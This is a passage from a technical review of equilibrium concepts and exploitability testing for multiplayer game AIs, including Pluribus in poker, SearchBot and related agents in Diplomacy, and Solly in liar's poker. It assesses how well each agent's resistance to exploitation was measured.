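The other two games show why Marris and colleagues also report payoffs. In Trade Comm, two players each receive an item in secret, send each other one signal, and then choose a trade. Both earn 1 if the trades are compatible and 0 otherwise. Players can easily settle on an equilibrium with fewer successful trades than possible, where the gap is still zero. In the three-item version, all the meta-solvers that chose an exact CCE reached the highest possible payoff, while those from earlier versions of PSRO did not. JPSRO also found the highest possible total payoff in Sheriff,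 a negotiation game between a smuggler and an inspector who can be bribed.

Liu and colleagues adapted JPSRO to larger environments by storing all the players' policies in one neural network, so that new policies can reuse skills such as movement and memory. Training one policy can change the others, so they keep a frozen copy of the network during each iteration and train the new network to preserve the old policies. In small games, where they could calculate the gap exactly, their method converged about as fast as the original JPSRO. They also used it for simulated robot control and a capture-the-flag game. In these larger environments, the best responses come from reinforcement learning, so the measured gap is only a lower bound.

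### More kinds of deviation in sequential games

In a game with many moves, the meaning of "disobeying a recommendation" depends on when the player learns what the recommendation is. Imagine a driver whose route has several junctions, with a mediator who has already chosen what to recommend at each. Four versions of the equilibrium differ in what the driver knows when deciding whether to disobey:

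| Equilibrium | When the driver decides |
| --- | --- |
| Normal-form CE | Before leaving home, after seeing the recommendations for every junction |
| Extensive-form CE | At each junction, after seeing the recommendation for that junction |
| Extensive-form CCE | At each junction, before seeing the recommendation for that junction |
| Normal-form CCE | Before leaving home, without seeing any recommendations |

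A driver who knows more has more ways to profit from disobeying, so fewer distributions qualify as equilibria. Each type of equilibrium in the table is also an equilibrium of every type below it. Marris and colleagues chose the normal-form versions for JPSRO partly because the normal-form CCE has the weakest conditions and so allows the highest total payoff. The normal-form versions also require only one message to each player, sent before the game starts.

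Mao and colleagues use a more general definition of regret that covers all such cases. It starts with a set of deviations, which are rules for changing what the player did. Regret is how much the best rule in the set would have added to the player's earnings. A player is "hindsight rational" with respect to that set if its average regret goes to zero, so that in the long run none of the rules would have raised its average earnings. External regret uses the rules that always play one fixed action, and swap regret uses all the rules that replace one action with another.

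The set of allowed deviations can matter even when two papers use the same name for their gap. Cai and colleagues let a player in a Markov game base its deviation on the full history of play, and they note that earlier work allowed deviations to depend only on the current state and the recommended action. A distribution could have a CE gap of zero by the earlier definition and still leave a player with a profitable deviation that uses the history. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which deviations it covers.

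### How long a record the CE gap needs

The CE gap is more demanding than the CCE gap, and Soleymani and colleagues show that reducing it to ε can require a distribution that includes more joint actions. In two-player games with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the number of different joint actions needed in the worst case is on the order of log N / ε² for a CCE and (log N)² / ε⁴ for a CE, so halving ε multiplies the number by 4 for a CCE and by 16 for a CE. The CE result holds for large games and values of ε that are not too small.

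Rock-paper-scissors helps show why. A distribution over three joint actions (both play rock, both play paper, both play scissors) can be an exact CCE but not a CE, because each recommendation reveals the opponent's move and the player can switch to the move that beats it. A CE must pair each recommended move with all three of the opponent's moves, which requires all nine joint actions. In larger games, recommendations from a distribution with few joint actions also reveal too much about what the opponent will do.

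The hard cases in the proof are zero-sum games with random payoffs. Correlation doesn't help in these games because two independent, nearly optimal strategies already achieve the same order of (log N)² / ε⁴. Soleymani and colleagues point out that, for learning algorithms that see only the moves played, a short record of those moves can't serve as proof that the players have reached an approximate CE in such games.

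### Dominated actions

A CCE can consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would use. Suppose drivers in the traffic-light game can also honk, which costs the driver 0.1 and affects nobody else. Honking is strictly dominated, meaning that some other action pays more whatever the other driver does. Suppose also that the light recommends that one driver go while honking and the other wait while honking, with the roles chosen at random. Each driver earns 0.4 on average by obeying. A driver who declines the signal must choose one action for all occasions, and the best choice, waiting silently, pays 0. The CCE gap is therefore zero even though both drivers honk every time.

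Each driver would gain 0.1 by following the light without honking. The CCE condition covers only deviations to a fixed action, so it excludes this one. The CE condition also covers deviations that depend on the recommendation, such as dropping the honk from each one, so the CE gap is 0.2. More generally, a strictly dominated action never appears in an exact CE, because a player told to use it would gain by switching to the action that dominates it.

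Using the CE gap therefore avoids this objection, but it requires training more best responses and keeping longer records. Definitions of an approximate CE also differ. Marris and colleagues call a distribution an ε-CE if no single substitution gains more than ε, with the gain weighted by how often the recommendation occurs. Each of the two honking recommendations occurs half the time, so this ε is 0.05. Soleymani and colleagues let the player make all its substitutions at once, which gives 0.1. With hundreds of possible recommendations, the difference could be far larger.

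### Agreeing on an equilibrium

A mediator solves only part of the coordination problem from the earlier examples, because the players still have to agree on which distribution it will use. The traffic-light game has infinitely many correlated equilibria, including one in which driver 1 always goes. Marris and colleagues accept this objection and say that independent agents cannot work out what to do directly from either Nash or correlated equilibria. They add that the problem disappears if the mediator is part of the game, as a real traffic light is. Someone still has to choose how the light behaves, and must know every player's payoffs to check that the players will obey it.

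One response is to agree on a rule that always picks a single equilibrium. Maximising the total payoff is not enough, because in the traffic-light game any mixture of "driver 1 goes" and "driver 2 goes" gives the same total. Marris and colleagues propose choosing the CE that spreads its probability most evenly over the joint actions, in the sense of minimising the sum of the squared probabilities. They prove that exactly one such equilibrium always exists, and it can be found by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

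A rule that selects a unique equilibrium can still select a poor one. With the payoffs used here, the basic rule has each driver go alone about 33% of the time, both wait 31% of the time, and both go 3% of the time. The average payoff is zero because the rule allows so many crashes that any more would make a green light not worth obeying. A variant that first makes the incentive to obey as strong as possible selects the familiar traffic light, which lets each driver go half the time. Both equilibria have a gap of zero.

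### When the mediator is missing

The most serious objection to evaluating agents with these gaps is that agents may train with correlation and then have to play without it, as in the broken traffic light example. Agents that can share a random seed or a clock during play can keep the correlation. Otherwise, the relevant measure is the NashConv of their marginal strategies, or the vulnerability of those strategies if the opponents may be unfamiliar. Losing the correlation does little harm in games close to constant-sum polymatrix games, for the reasons MacQueen and Wright give, but it can do great harm in other games.

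Another option is to train the players so that there is little correlation to lose. Sychrovský and colleagues do this with a modified form of CFR. At each decision, a neural network predicts the player's next regrets, and the algorithm chooses its action probabilities as if it had already observed them. Because the predictions are bounded, the algorithm keeps its no-regret guarantee and still converges to a CCE, however inaccurate they are. The network can therefore be trained to steer play towards a CCE with as little correlation as possible, rather than to predict regrets accurately.

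Sychrovský and colleagues measure correlation by mutual information, which is how much one player's behaviour reveals about the others'. It is zero when the players act independently, and a coarse correlated equilibrium with independent players is a Nash equilibrium. Calculating it directly would require listing every pure strategy, so in games with many moves they compare the probabilities of reaching each possible ending under the average joint play with those under each player's separately averaged strategy. If the two sets of probabilities match, the players lose nothing by playing their separately averaged strategies without the shared history. They also prove a bound on how far the result can be from a Nash equilibrium, based on the remaining correlation.

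They tested the method on a family of one-shot games in which earlier regret-minimising algorithms usually ended up with correlated play, and on Leduc poker with slightly altered rules that made it general-sum, which was enough to stop those algorithms from reliably approaching a Nash equilibrium. The trained version got significantly closer to a Nash equilibrium in both cases. They also report the closest approximation of a Nash equilibrium in three-player Leduc poker that they know of. This is good evidence that the correlation in a CCE is often avoidable, at least in small games. However, the network learns from a particular game or family of games, and in any other game the only guarantee is convergence to a CCE.

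## Why could Pluribus not be certified as unexploitable?

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its strategy comes from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), like that of Cepheus, the program for two-player limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues could calculate the most that any opponent could win from Cepheus. Nobody has published such a figure for Pluribus, because computing a best response to it would take too much computation and Pluribus's code is private. Even a proof that Pluribus played an exact equilibrium strategy would not limit how much five arbitrary opponents could win from it.

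Brown and Sandholm set out to build a program that consistently beats human opponents, including elite professionals, not to provide such a number. Equilibrium strategies lose their guarantees with more than two players, as the Lemonade Stand Game illustrates, and Brown and Sandholm did not think any other game-theoretic concept had convincingly solved the problem. They wrote that their goal "should not be a specific game-theoretic solution concept".

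### How Pluribus chooses its actions

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. In Pluribus's matches, everyone started each hand with $10,000 in chips, and the big blind was $100. Players could raise by any whole-dollar amount they had the chips to cover.

Pluribus first computed a blueprint strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single 64-core server. The blueprint covers a simplified version of the game, or abstraction, that allows between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision. In each betting round after the first, the abstraction also sorts card combinations into 200 groups and treats all the combinations in a group alike. The last round has about 2.4 billion strategically distinct combinations, so each group contains about 12 million on average.

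During a match, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches for a better strategy for its current situation, again using CFR. When many players are still in the hand, the search can't reach the end of the game, so it stops early and lets each player choose among four ways of continuing. These are the blueprint and three versions of it: one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. Without this choice, the search could go wrong in the same way as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

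Pluribus does not adapt to how its opponents played in earlier hands, so a best response to it is well defined in principle.

### The cost of a best response

To compute a best response, an attacker needs the probability of every action Pluribus might take in every situation the attacker could bring about. Cepheus stores those probabilities in a table, but Pluribus stores only its blueprint and computes the probabilities it uses after the first round by searching during play.

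By a rough calculation, finding Pluribus's action probabilities on the last betting round after just one sequence of bets would take at least 52 million seconds, or about 20 months. Pluribus runs a new search at the start of each round, and a search takes between 1 and 33 seconds. There are about 52 million ways to deal the shared cards, counting the first three as a set because they appear together. Treating the suits as interchangeable might reduce the time to 25 days. But the blueprint's simplified game has 664,845,654 betting sequences, according to the supplement to *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), and real opponents can choose many more bet sizes. The searches also use random sampling, so repeating one may give slightly different probabilities.

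Even two-player no-limit hold'em is too large to compute an exact best response. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a strong program for that game, therefore tests the program with local best response, an attack that needs less computation. At each decision, the attacker tries a fixed list of actions and picks the one that looks best locally. A longer list does not always produce a stronger attack, because the action that looks best locally may turn out badly later.

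Someone with a copy of Pluribus could have tried an attack of this kind, or trained an attacker as Timbers and colleagues did, but it would have been slow. Six copies of Pluribus take about 20 seconds to play a hand, so a million training hands would take around 230 days on one machine. Attacking the blueprint alone would be much faster, but it would test a strategy that Pluribus stops using after the first round. Brown and Sandholm report no attack on either Pluribus or its blueprint.

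### Search without guarantees

Pluribus's search method gives reason to suspect that a good attacker could exploit it. To estimate which cards its opponents hold, Pluribus calculates what it would have done in their place with each possible hand and assumes that they did the same. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe search, and they say it lacks performance guarantees even in two-player zero-sum games and in some cases produces highly exploitable strategies. For example, if an opponent raises with weak cards where Pluribus would raise only with strong ones, Pluribus will overestimate that opponent's hand and may fold too often.

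Safe search methods exist for two-player zero-sum games, but they tend to win less than unsafe search in head-to-head play. Unsafe search is also about four times faster in six-player poker, because it can ignore hands that a player would already have folded. Brown and Sandholm reduced the risk of unsafe search by starting each search at the beginning of the current betting round, so that it accounts for opponents having played differently at any point in that round. This doesn't correct wrong conclusions from earlier rounds.

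Pluribus also departs from standard CFR by playing the strategy from the last iteration of its search instead of the average over all iterations. Brown and Sandholm chose this because the average still gives some weight to poor actions from early iterations. They acknowledge that it could make Pluribus more exploitable, but say that the last strategy is too unpredictable to exploit in practice. This is plausible, since the last strategy depends on random samples that opponents can't see, but Brown and Sandholm give no measurement to support it.

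### Private code

Outsiders could not attempt any of these attacks because Brown and Sandholm did not release the code. They judged that the risks outweighed the benefits because people play poker for money. In *Pluribus*, a forum thread about the program, gwern quotes Brown as saying that the poker world would not be happy about a release. Professionals had largely stopped playing two-player limit hold'em, Cepheus's game, but six-player no-limit was very popular. Licensing was also a commercial obstacle, since two companies partly owned by Brown and Sandholm hold exclusive licences to earlier code that makes up most of Pluribus.

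Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main algorithms, and training cost little, so a capable team could probably build a similar program. It would not be the same program that played the professionals, because the developers chose the raise sizes by hand, based on what earlier versions had used, and the training relied on random samples. A successful attack on a rebuilt version would show that programs of this kind can be exploitable, but not how much the original could lose.

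### What a NashConv of zero would guarantee

If someone overcame these obstacles and found that six copies of Pluribus had a NashConv of exactly zero, then five copies playing against one newcomer would not lose chips as a group, on average, if the players took turns in each seat. Six copies rotating this way break even on average, so the newcomer's average winnings equal its average deviation gain, which can't be positive when NashConv is zero. If a newcomer did win an average of 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand, NashConv would be at least 60 thousandths, since it adds up the gains in all six seats.

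That guarantee would not cover one copy of Pluribus at a table with five newcomers, because five players would have changed their strategies at once. If MacQueen and Wright are right that skilled hold'em players stay in a part of the game that is nearly polymatrix, Pluribus would be at little risk from other skilled players, but not necessarily from arbitrary opponents.

No one has shown that Pluribus is close to an equilibrium. CFR does not guarantee this with six players, and Brown and Sandholm say there is therefore no theoretical benefit to using the average strategy instead of the current one, although they did use averages in the blueprint.

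### The matches against professionals

The matches had two formats, which correspond to the two tables just described. In one, a professional played against five copies of Pluribus. A positive long-run win rate for the professional would prove that Pluribus was not in equilibrium with copies of itself. In the other, five professionals played against one copy of Pluribus, which tested its vulnerability to those particular opponents.

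Brown and Sandholm measured win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand at a six-player table loses 250. All the professionals had won more than $1 million playing poker. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, also faced five copies of Pluribus. He played after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper, so his result comes from Facebook AI's announcement (2019).

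| Match | Hands | Pluribus's advantage | Standard error | Two-sided 95% interval | One-tailed p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | −1 to 97 | 0.028 |
| Darren Elias and five copies | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | −3 to 83 | 0.033 |
| Chris Ferguson and five copies | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | −14 to 65 | 0.107 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 3 to 62 | 0.014 |
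| Linus Loeliger and five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | −15 to 25 | Not given |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good for Pluribus if its true advantage were zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which measures evidence in only one direction and is reasonable if the only question is whether Pluribus wins. A two-tailed test would double the p-value of the match against five professionals to about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For this match it runs from a tiny loss to a win rate of 97, so the result is good evidence that Pluribus was not losing but leaves the size of its advantage very uncertain.

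The professionals played 13 hands beyond the planned 10,000, and including just those 13 would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9. Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021 for this match instead of 0.028, and including the extra hands would give about 0.021.

*SpinGPT* (2025) also notes that Loeliger came close to breaking even. His interval extends to a win rate of 15 against Pluribus, so the match doesn't rule out a small edge for him. Facebook AI reports that the three professionals who played against five copies of Pluribus lost an average of 23. Assuming the three results are independent, combining their standard errors gives an interval of about 3 to 44. Pluribus thus beat this group on average, but the evidence that it outplayed Loeliger is weak.

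### Removing luck from the results

Poker results are so noisy that raw winnings over 10,000 hands are of little use. Schmid gives the example of Claudico, an earlier two-player program that lost to professionals by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Even over 80,000 hands, that result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Brown and Sandholm therefore used AIVAT, a method that removes some of the luck from each result without changing the long-run average. Suppose Pluribus calls a bet half the time and folds half the time. Calling is estimated in advance to be worth $200 from this point on and folding $0, so the average is $100. If Pluribus calls, AIVAT subtracts the $200 and adds the $100, so a $500 win is recorded as $400. If Pluribus folds, AIVAT records $100 instead of $0.

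A bad estimate makes the result noisier but does not bias it toward either side. Suppose calling is really worth c dollars on average. AIVAT then records an average of c − 100 after a call and 100 after a fold. The mean of those two amounts is c/2, which is exactly what Pluribus earns on average without the correction.

AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the cards. When Pluribus gets a good hand, AIVAT subtracts the hand's estimated advantage over an average deal. Because Pluribus calculates a strategy for every hand it might hold, AIVAT can also estimate what Pluribus would have earned with the other hands. AIVAT cannot correct for the humans' decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities with which they chose their actions.

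In the matches with five copies, Brown and Sandholm also replayed every hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. The sixth copy must break even in the long run, so the subtraction removes more luck without favouring anyone.

According to Brown and Sandholm, AIVAT reduces variance by a factor of about nine in practice, which makes 10,000 hands about as informative as 90,000 without it. The reduction was even larger in DeepStack's matches against professionals, where the program's win rate was 492 ± 220 without AIVAT and 486 ± 40 with it.

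In *Playing the Player*, a company white paper about a rival poker program, Paterson and Sanders (2025) object that the published hands show a net loss for Pluribus before AIVAT is applied. They describe AIVAT as a score for how closely Pluribus followed the strategy of a more powerful version of itself. Such a method would be circular, but their description doesn't match the formula that Brown and Sandholm give. AIVAT still counts the chips Pluribus wins or loses, and it doesn't reward a decision for agreeing with a baseline.

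The raw loss is also unsurprising, so it is weak evidence against Pluribus. If the variance without AIVAT was nine times higher, the standard error would have been about 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand instead of 25. A program with a true win rate of 48 would then show a loss after 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time. In Paterson and Sanders's trial of their program, results over stretches of 10,000 hands varied by as much as 180, and they conclude that 10,000 hands are too few to be reliable.

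### How hard did the professionals look for weaknesses?

Humans have often learned to beat game-playing programs that had defeated top players. Brown and Sandholm mention Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 as examples. Facebook AI therefore emphasises that the professionals who played Pluribus had "ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt".

The conditions helped the professionals. They knew which player was Pluribus, kept the same aliases throughout so that they could track one another's habits, and could take as long as they liked over a decision. The match with five professionals lasted 12 days. In the answers that gwern quotes, Brown said that Pluribus's results showed no sign of getting worse over that time, and that the professionals he spoke to did not seem to have found any weaknesses or to expect to with more time.

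But the late discovery of a weakness would have been hard to see in the results. If the hands were spread evenly, the last two days contained about 1,700 of them, and the standard error of Pluribus's win rate over those days would be about 60. Even a drop of 100 in the win rate would not have been statistically significant. Many of the professionals also had little time to learn. Seven of the 13 played fewer than 3,000 hands, and one played only 488.

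The pay gave the professionals a reason to play well, though not specifically to beat Pluribus. In the match with five professionals, each player's pay averaged $1 per hand and could range from $0.40 to $1.60, changing by half a cent for every thousandth of a big blind in their win rate. The win rate covered the whole table, so chips won from a weaker human counted as much as chips won from Pluribus. The total was fixed at $50,000, so the five would have earned no more as a group if they had found a way to beat Pluribus together. In the other format, Elias and Ferguson each received $2,000, with another $2,000 for whichever of them did better.

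*Hold Em or Fold Em: This AI Bluffs with the Best*, in the Las Vegas Sun, reports that Elias found weaknesses in an early version, including that it bluffed too often. The developers changed and retrained the program after he and other players made suggestions, and Elias later said that he could no longer find any holes. Experienced players can thus spot some flaws in self-play strategies, but they may miss others that a program would find by calculation, so Elias's failure to find more doesn't show that the remaining flaws were small. A commenter in the forum thread reports that another professional from the matches still thought Pluribus had holes, but the comment is second-hand and doesn't describe any.

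Neither format tested collusion. Brown and Sandholm asked the five professionals not to collude, as the rules of poker require, and the professionals did not know who was behind the other aliases. The copies of Pluribus could not deliberately work together because they did not know who their opponents were or adapt to them. Facebook AI notes that poker gives players limited opportunity to communicate and collude, and that the approach may fail in other settings.

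Opponents' limited opportunity to exploit Pluribus is a reasonable defence of it as a poker player, but its worst-case losses remain unmeasured. If two opponents secretly told each other their cards, their bets would depend on both hands, but Pluribus would interpret each player's bets as if that player knew only one. How much Pluribus would lose as a result is unknown.

### What later researchers did with the hands

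Brown and Sandholm released the hands from the experiment, and *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) republished them in an open format. The hands record what Pluribus did, which reveals only a small part of its strategy. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, counted 9,933 decisions by Pluribus to play or fold before the shared cards appeared. That is an average of about 59 decisions for each of the 169 strategically distinct starting hands, or about ten for each seat at the table, and those ten came after different bets by the other players. In later rounds, the great majority of possible situations never occurred. An attacker could learn some of Pluribus's habits before the shared cards appear, but could not reconstruct enough of its strategy to calculate a best response.

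Haaf and colleagues used the hands to study how players react to winning and losing. They report that Pluribus took fewer risks after a significant win or loss, while the humans took more. Pluribus's strategy does not depend on the results of earlier hands, so this pattern more likely comes from chance, from differences in the situations that followed wins and losses, or from the statistical model than from a habit that an opponent might exploit. Haaf and colleagues had to use the same hands to estimate the chances and payoffs that players faced, and they note that some players in the data may be mislabelled.

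None of this work tried to find a strategy that beats Pluribus, and apparently no other published work has either. Without the code, an attempt would have to start from the published hands or a rebuilt version. The lack of a known exploit is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

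## How have other multiplayer agents been tested for exploitability?

Since Pluribus, researchers have trained attackers against several other multiplayer agents. They put fixed copies of the agent in every seat but one. The copies never adapt, so to the remaining player they are part of the environment, like the deal of the cards. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then look for a strategy that earns as much as possible in the free seat. The result is an estimate of that seat's deviation gain:

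measured gain of i = uᵢ(attacker, copies elsewhere) − uᵢ(copies in every seat)

A true best response earns at least as much as any attacker, so apart from sampling error the measured gain is a lower bound.

In an asymmetric game, each seat needs its own attacker. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, each of the seven players controls a different country, so a strategy for England won't work for Turkey. Testing only some seats still gives a lower bound on NashConv, because the omitted seats' gains can't be negative.

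Diplomacy scores add up to 1, so seven copies of any agent average 1/7, or 14.3%, over the seven countries. If attackers average 40% over the same countries, they gain 25.7 percentage points on average, and NashConv is at least seven times that, or 1.8. The highest possible NashConv is 6, reached when attackers always win.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the attacker may have trained too briefly or converged on a mediocre strategy. As with Pluribus, even an exact best response would show only how much one attacker can win against copies of the agent. It would leave open how much a single copy could lose when all its opponents are attackers.

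### Few-shot exploitability in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, which almost always requires help from rivals. In the "no-press" variant, players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves.

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, estimate that each turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders. An exact best response is therefore out of reach, and they use an approximation called Sampled Best Response. On each turn, the attacker does the following:

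1. It draws a few samples of the orders that the other six players might give, using the frozen agent's own policy.
2. It draws a set of candidate orders for its own units.
3. It combines each candidate with each sample, works out the resulting position from the rules, and uses a neural network to estimate its final score from there.
4. It plays the candidate with the highest average estimate.

For few-shot exploitability, the attacker gets only one, two or four samples from the tested agent's policy each turn. Its candidate actions come from a network that imitates human players, and its score estimates come from a separate training run. All the tested agents therefore face the same attacker, which knows nothing about them except the samples. Anthony and colleagues chose this measure because people had learned to exploit earlier Diplomacy programs within a few games. The analogy to human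 play is loose, since a human can't draw fresh samples from an opponent's policy every turn.

They also looked for the strongest attack, using an attacker that adds candidates from the agent's own policy and estimates scores with the agent's own network.

The agents came from three training methods, which all start by imitating human play and then repeatedly learn to copy Sampled Best Responses to earlier policies. Iterated best response responds only to the latest version of the agent. The other two methods approximate fictitious play, either by training one network on the average of all past responses or by responding to a mixture of saved versions. The table gives the attackers' scores from Anthony and colleagues' appendix, in percentage points above 14.3%.

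| Training method | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Strongest attack, 1 sample | Strongest attack, 4 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated best response | 0.8 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 34.1 |
| Fictitious play, averaged network | 10.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| Fictitious play, saved versions | 2.1 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 41.1 |

With one sample per turn, the few-shot attacker only just reached an equal share against two of the agents. With four samples and inside knowledge, the strongest attackers scored between 48% and 55%, more than three times an equal share. (The main text gives only the 48% figure.) The agent trained against saved versions was among the hardest for the few-shot attacker to exploit, but the easiest for the strongest attacker. A ranking by exploitability can therefore depend on the attacker used.

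Training reduced few-shot exploitability but had little effect on the strongest attack that Anthony and colleagues found. The agents trained by responding to attacks of the same general kind, so some of the few-shot improvement may be specific to that kind. The attacker plans only one turn at a time and relies on estimates for the rest of the game. An attacker that planned a betrayal several turns ahead might win more.

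These weaknesses did not show up in ordinary matches. A single copy of DipNet, an earlier program that imitates human players, scored only 1.4% against six copies of the agent trained against saved versions, whereas the strongest attacker scored about 55% against the same agent.

The networks were also harder to exploit when they chose their orders somewhat more randomly than in the matches. Predictable play is stronger against opponents who aren't looking for patterns, but it gives an attacker more patterns to exploit.

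A low score for the attacker doesn't necessarily mean the agent plays well. Anthony and colleagues point out that six copies could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it, so the attacker would do badly even if the copies were poor players. A single copy among six strangers would have no allies to help it punish a departure from the script.

### Attacking a copy of SearchBot

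Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built SearchBot, a program that is much harder to attack. SearchBot has a blueprint that imitates human play. Before each turn, it improves on the blueprint with regret matching, the rule CFR uses at each decision, assuming everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. This takes at least a minute per turn, so training an attacker against SearchBot would have taken too much compute.

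Gray and colleagues instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot and attacked the imitation. They also attacked the blueprint, had two expert humans play against copies of each program, and tested BRBot, which searches for the best reply to the blueprint one turn at a time. An equal share is again 14.3%.

| Player in the free seat | Against six blueprints | Against six imitations of SearchBot | Against six SearchBots |
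| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert humans | 22.5% | Not reported | 5.7% |
| Trained attacker | At least 54% | At least 42% | Not run |
| BRBot | 69.3% | Not reported | 11.1% |

If the trained attackers played all seven countries equally often, NashConv is at least 2.8 for the blueprint and 1.9 for the imitation.

Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly far less exploitable than its imitation. This is plausible, because the imitation plays worse and makes mistakes that an attacker can learn to exploit. But the 42% is a lower bound for the imitation, and nobody has proved that the imitation is more exploitable than SearchBot, so that figure doesn't bound SearchBot's exploitability from above or below.

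The humans were Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. They played 35 games against each program, five with each country, and always faced SearchBot last, when they had the most practice. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans can't exploit SearchBot. That conclusion is fair given these results, though 35 games is a small sample.

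However, the same two experts scored only 22.5% against the blueprint, while the trained attacker scored at least 54% against it with the same amount of randomness in its play. Two of the best players in the world thus failed to find most of the blueprint's exploitability. Their failure against SearchBot is therefore only weak evidence that a trained attacker would fail too.

BRBot scored more against the blueprint than the trained attacker did, although the blueprint played more predictably in BRBot's test, which made it easier to exploit. BRBot lost to SearchBot, but it was computing replies to the blueprint, so the result doesn't test a best response to SearchBot.

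Gray and colleagues could measure deviation gains directly in one restricted setting, the game that SearchBot solves on a single turn, where each player has a limited list of orders and everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. The sum of the seven players' gains fell steadily as the search continued. They also averaged the strategies from two independent searches, and the average was about as close to equilibrium as either one. This suggests that the searches were finding compatible equilibria, so copies of SearchBot that search separately shouldn't run into the problem from the Lemonade Stand Game. These results are weak evidence about the full game, where an attacker can plan across turns and the copies don't return to the blueprint after one turn.

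Cicero, which followed in 2022, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in words before each turn. Its developers evaluated it by its performance against humans, according to *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025). These results don't show how much a best response would win. An attacker would have to search over messages, including promises it doesn't intend to keep, as well as moves.

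### An attacker for games with hidden information

Diplomacy hides only the players' simultaneous orders. In a card game or a negotiation, an attacker also has to guess the other players' private information. The search-based attacker of Timbers and colleagues lists every hidden state that fits what it has seen and calculates how likely each one is, which takes too much computation when there are many such states.

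In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) replace the list with a neural network that learns to generate plausible hidden states. They call the method Generative Best Response. The attacker learns while the opponents' strategies stay fixed. Before each action, the attacker repeatedly samples a hidden state from the network, uses Bayes' rule to infer which of the known opponent strategies it is probably facing, and simulates how play might continue. It then chooses the action it explored most often in these simulations. The games it plays provide new training data for the network.

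The attacker maximises its own payoff, whether or not other players lose by it, so the method works in general-sum games. If the network's predictions are poor, the attack is weaker, but the payoff it earns against the frozen agents is still a valid lower bound on the best possible payoff against them.

Li and colleagues used the method to train agents for Deal or No Deal, a two-player game in which the players divide books, hats and basketballs. Each player values the items differently, and those values are private. The best agents negotiated with people about as successfully as people did with each other, as measured by the players' total payoff and by the product of their gains over having no deal. This is good evidence that the method finds strong strategies in a general-sum game, but it doesn't measure anyone's exploitability, because the agents weren't attacking a frozen opponent.

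### Ranking agents without a best response

When no good attacker is available, researchers often rank a pool of agents against one another. They have applied one such method, α-Rank, to poker with three to five players. It starts from the payoffs for every combination of agents in the seats. It then models a process that swaps the agent in one seat at a time for another from the pool and usually keeps the swap if that seat's payoff rises. α-Rank ranks combinations by the share of time this process spends on them in the long run. With a finite selection strength, the result is unique, so researchers don't have to choose between equilibria, and it is much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

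Players in a highly ranked combination of strategies may still gain by deviating. In three-player matching pennies, suppose the pool contains only "always heads" and "always tails", which gives eight combinations. If players switch only when they gain by it, the process eventually cycles through six of these forever, and the six tie for the top rank. In each of the six, one player is losing and could gain 2 by switching, so NashConv is 2.

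A ranking also can't reveal a weakness that no agent in the pool exploits. In a rock-paper-scissors pool of "always rock" and "always scissors", "always rock" ranks first, even though it would lose every round to paper.

In their Diplomacy experiments, Anthony and colleagues set up a game in which each of seven players chooses a saved version of an agent to play on their behalf. At an approximate equilibrium of this game, the players mostly chose recent versions, so training was producing improvement within the pool instead of cycling. But the strongest attack the researchers could find remained about as successful over the same training.

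### Multiplayer agents in 2025 and 2026

Few recent multiplayer agents have faced a trained attacker. One exception is Solly, which Dewey and colleagues built for liar's poker. Each player holds a few secret digits, and players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. The last bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and loses one unit to each if it was wrong. Solly learned by self-play, using an algorithm that has convergence guarantees only for two players.

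In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each position against two frozen copies of Solly. Attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones, with no clear difference between positions. Payoffs sum to zero, so an average gain of 0.25 across three positions means a NashConv of at least about 0.75. The fully trained Solly is much harder to exploit than the early version, but it is not close to an exact equilibrium, since a player who made a successful final bid every round would win only 2 units per round.

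Dewey and colleagues describe the 0.25 as a lower bound. An attacker with a network four times as wide did no better, which makes it less likely that the original network was too small. But both attackers used the same learning algorithm, so they could have missed the same weaknesses.

Two former Wall Street players with long experience of the game played 100 hands against one copy of Solly. Solly won 0.17 units per hand with a standard error of 0.15, which isn't statistically significant. Nobody trained two attackers to play against one Solly. In a preliminary test, two copies of the language model o3 played against Solly. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3.

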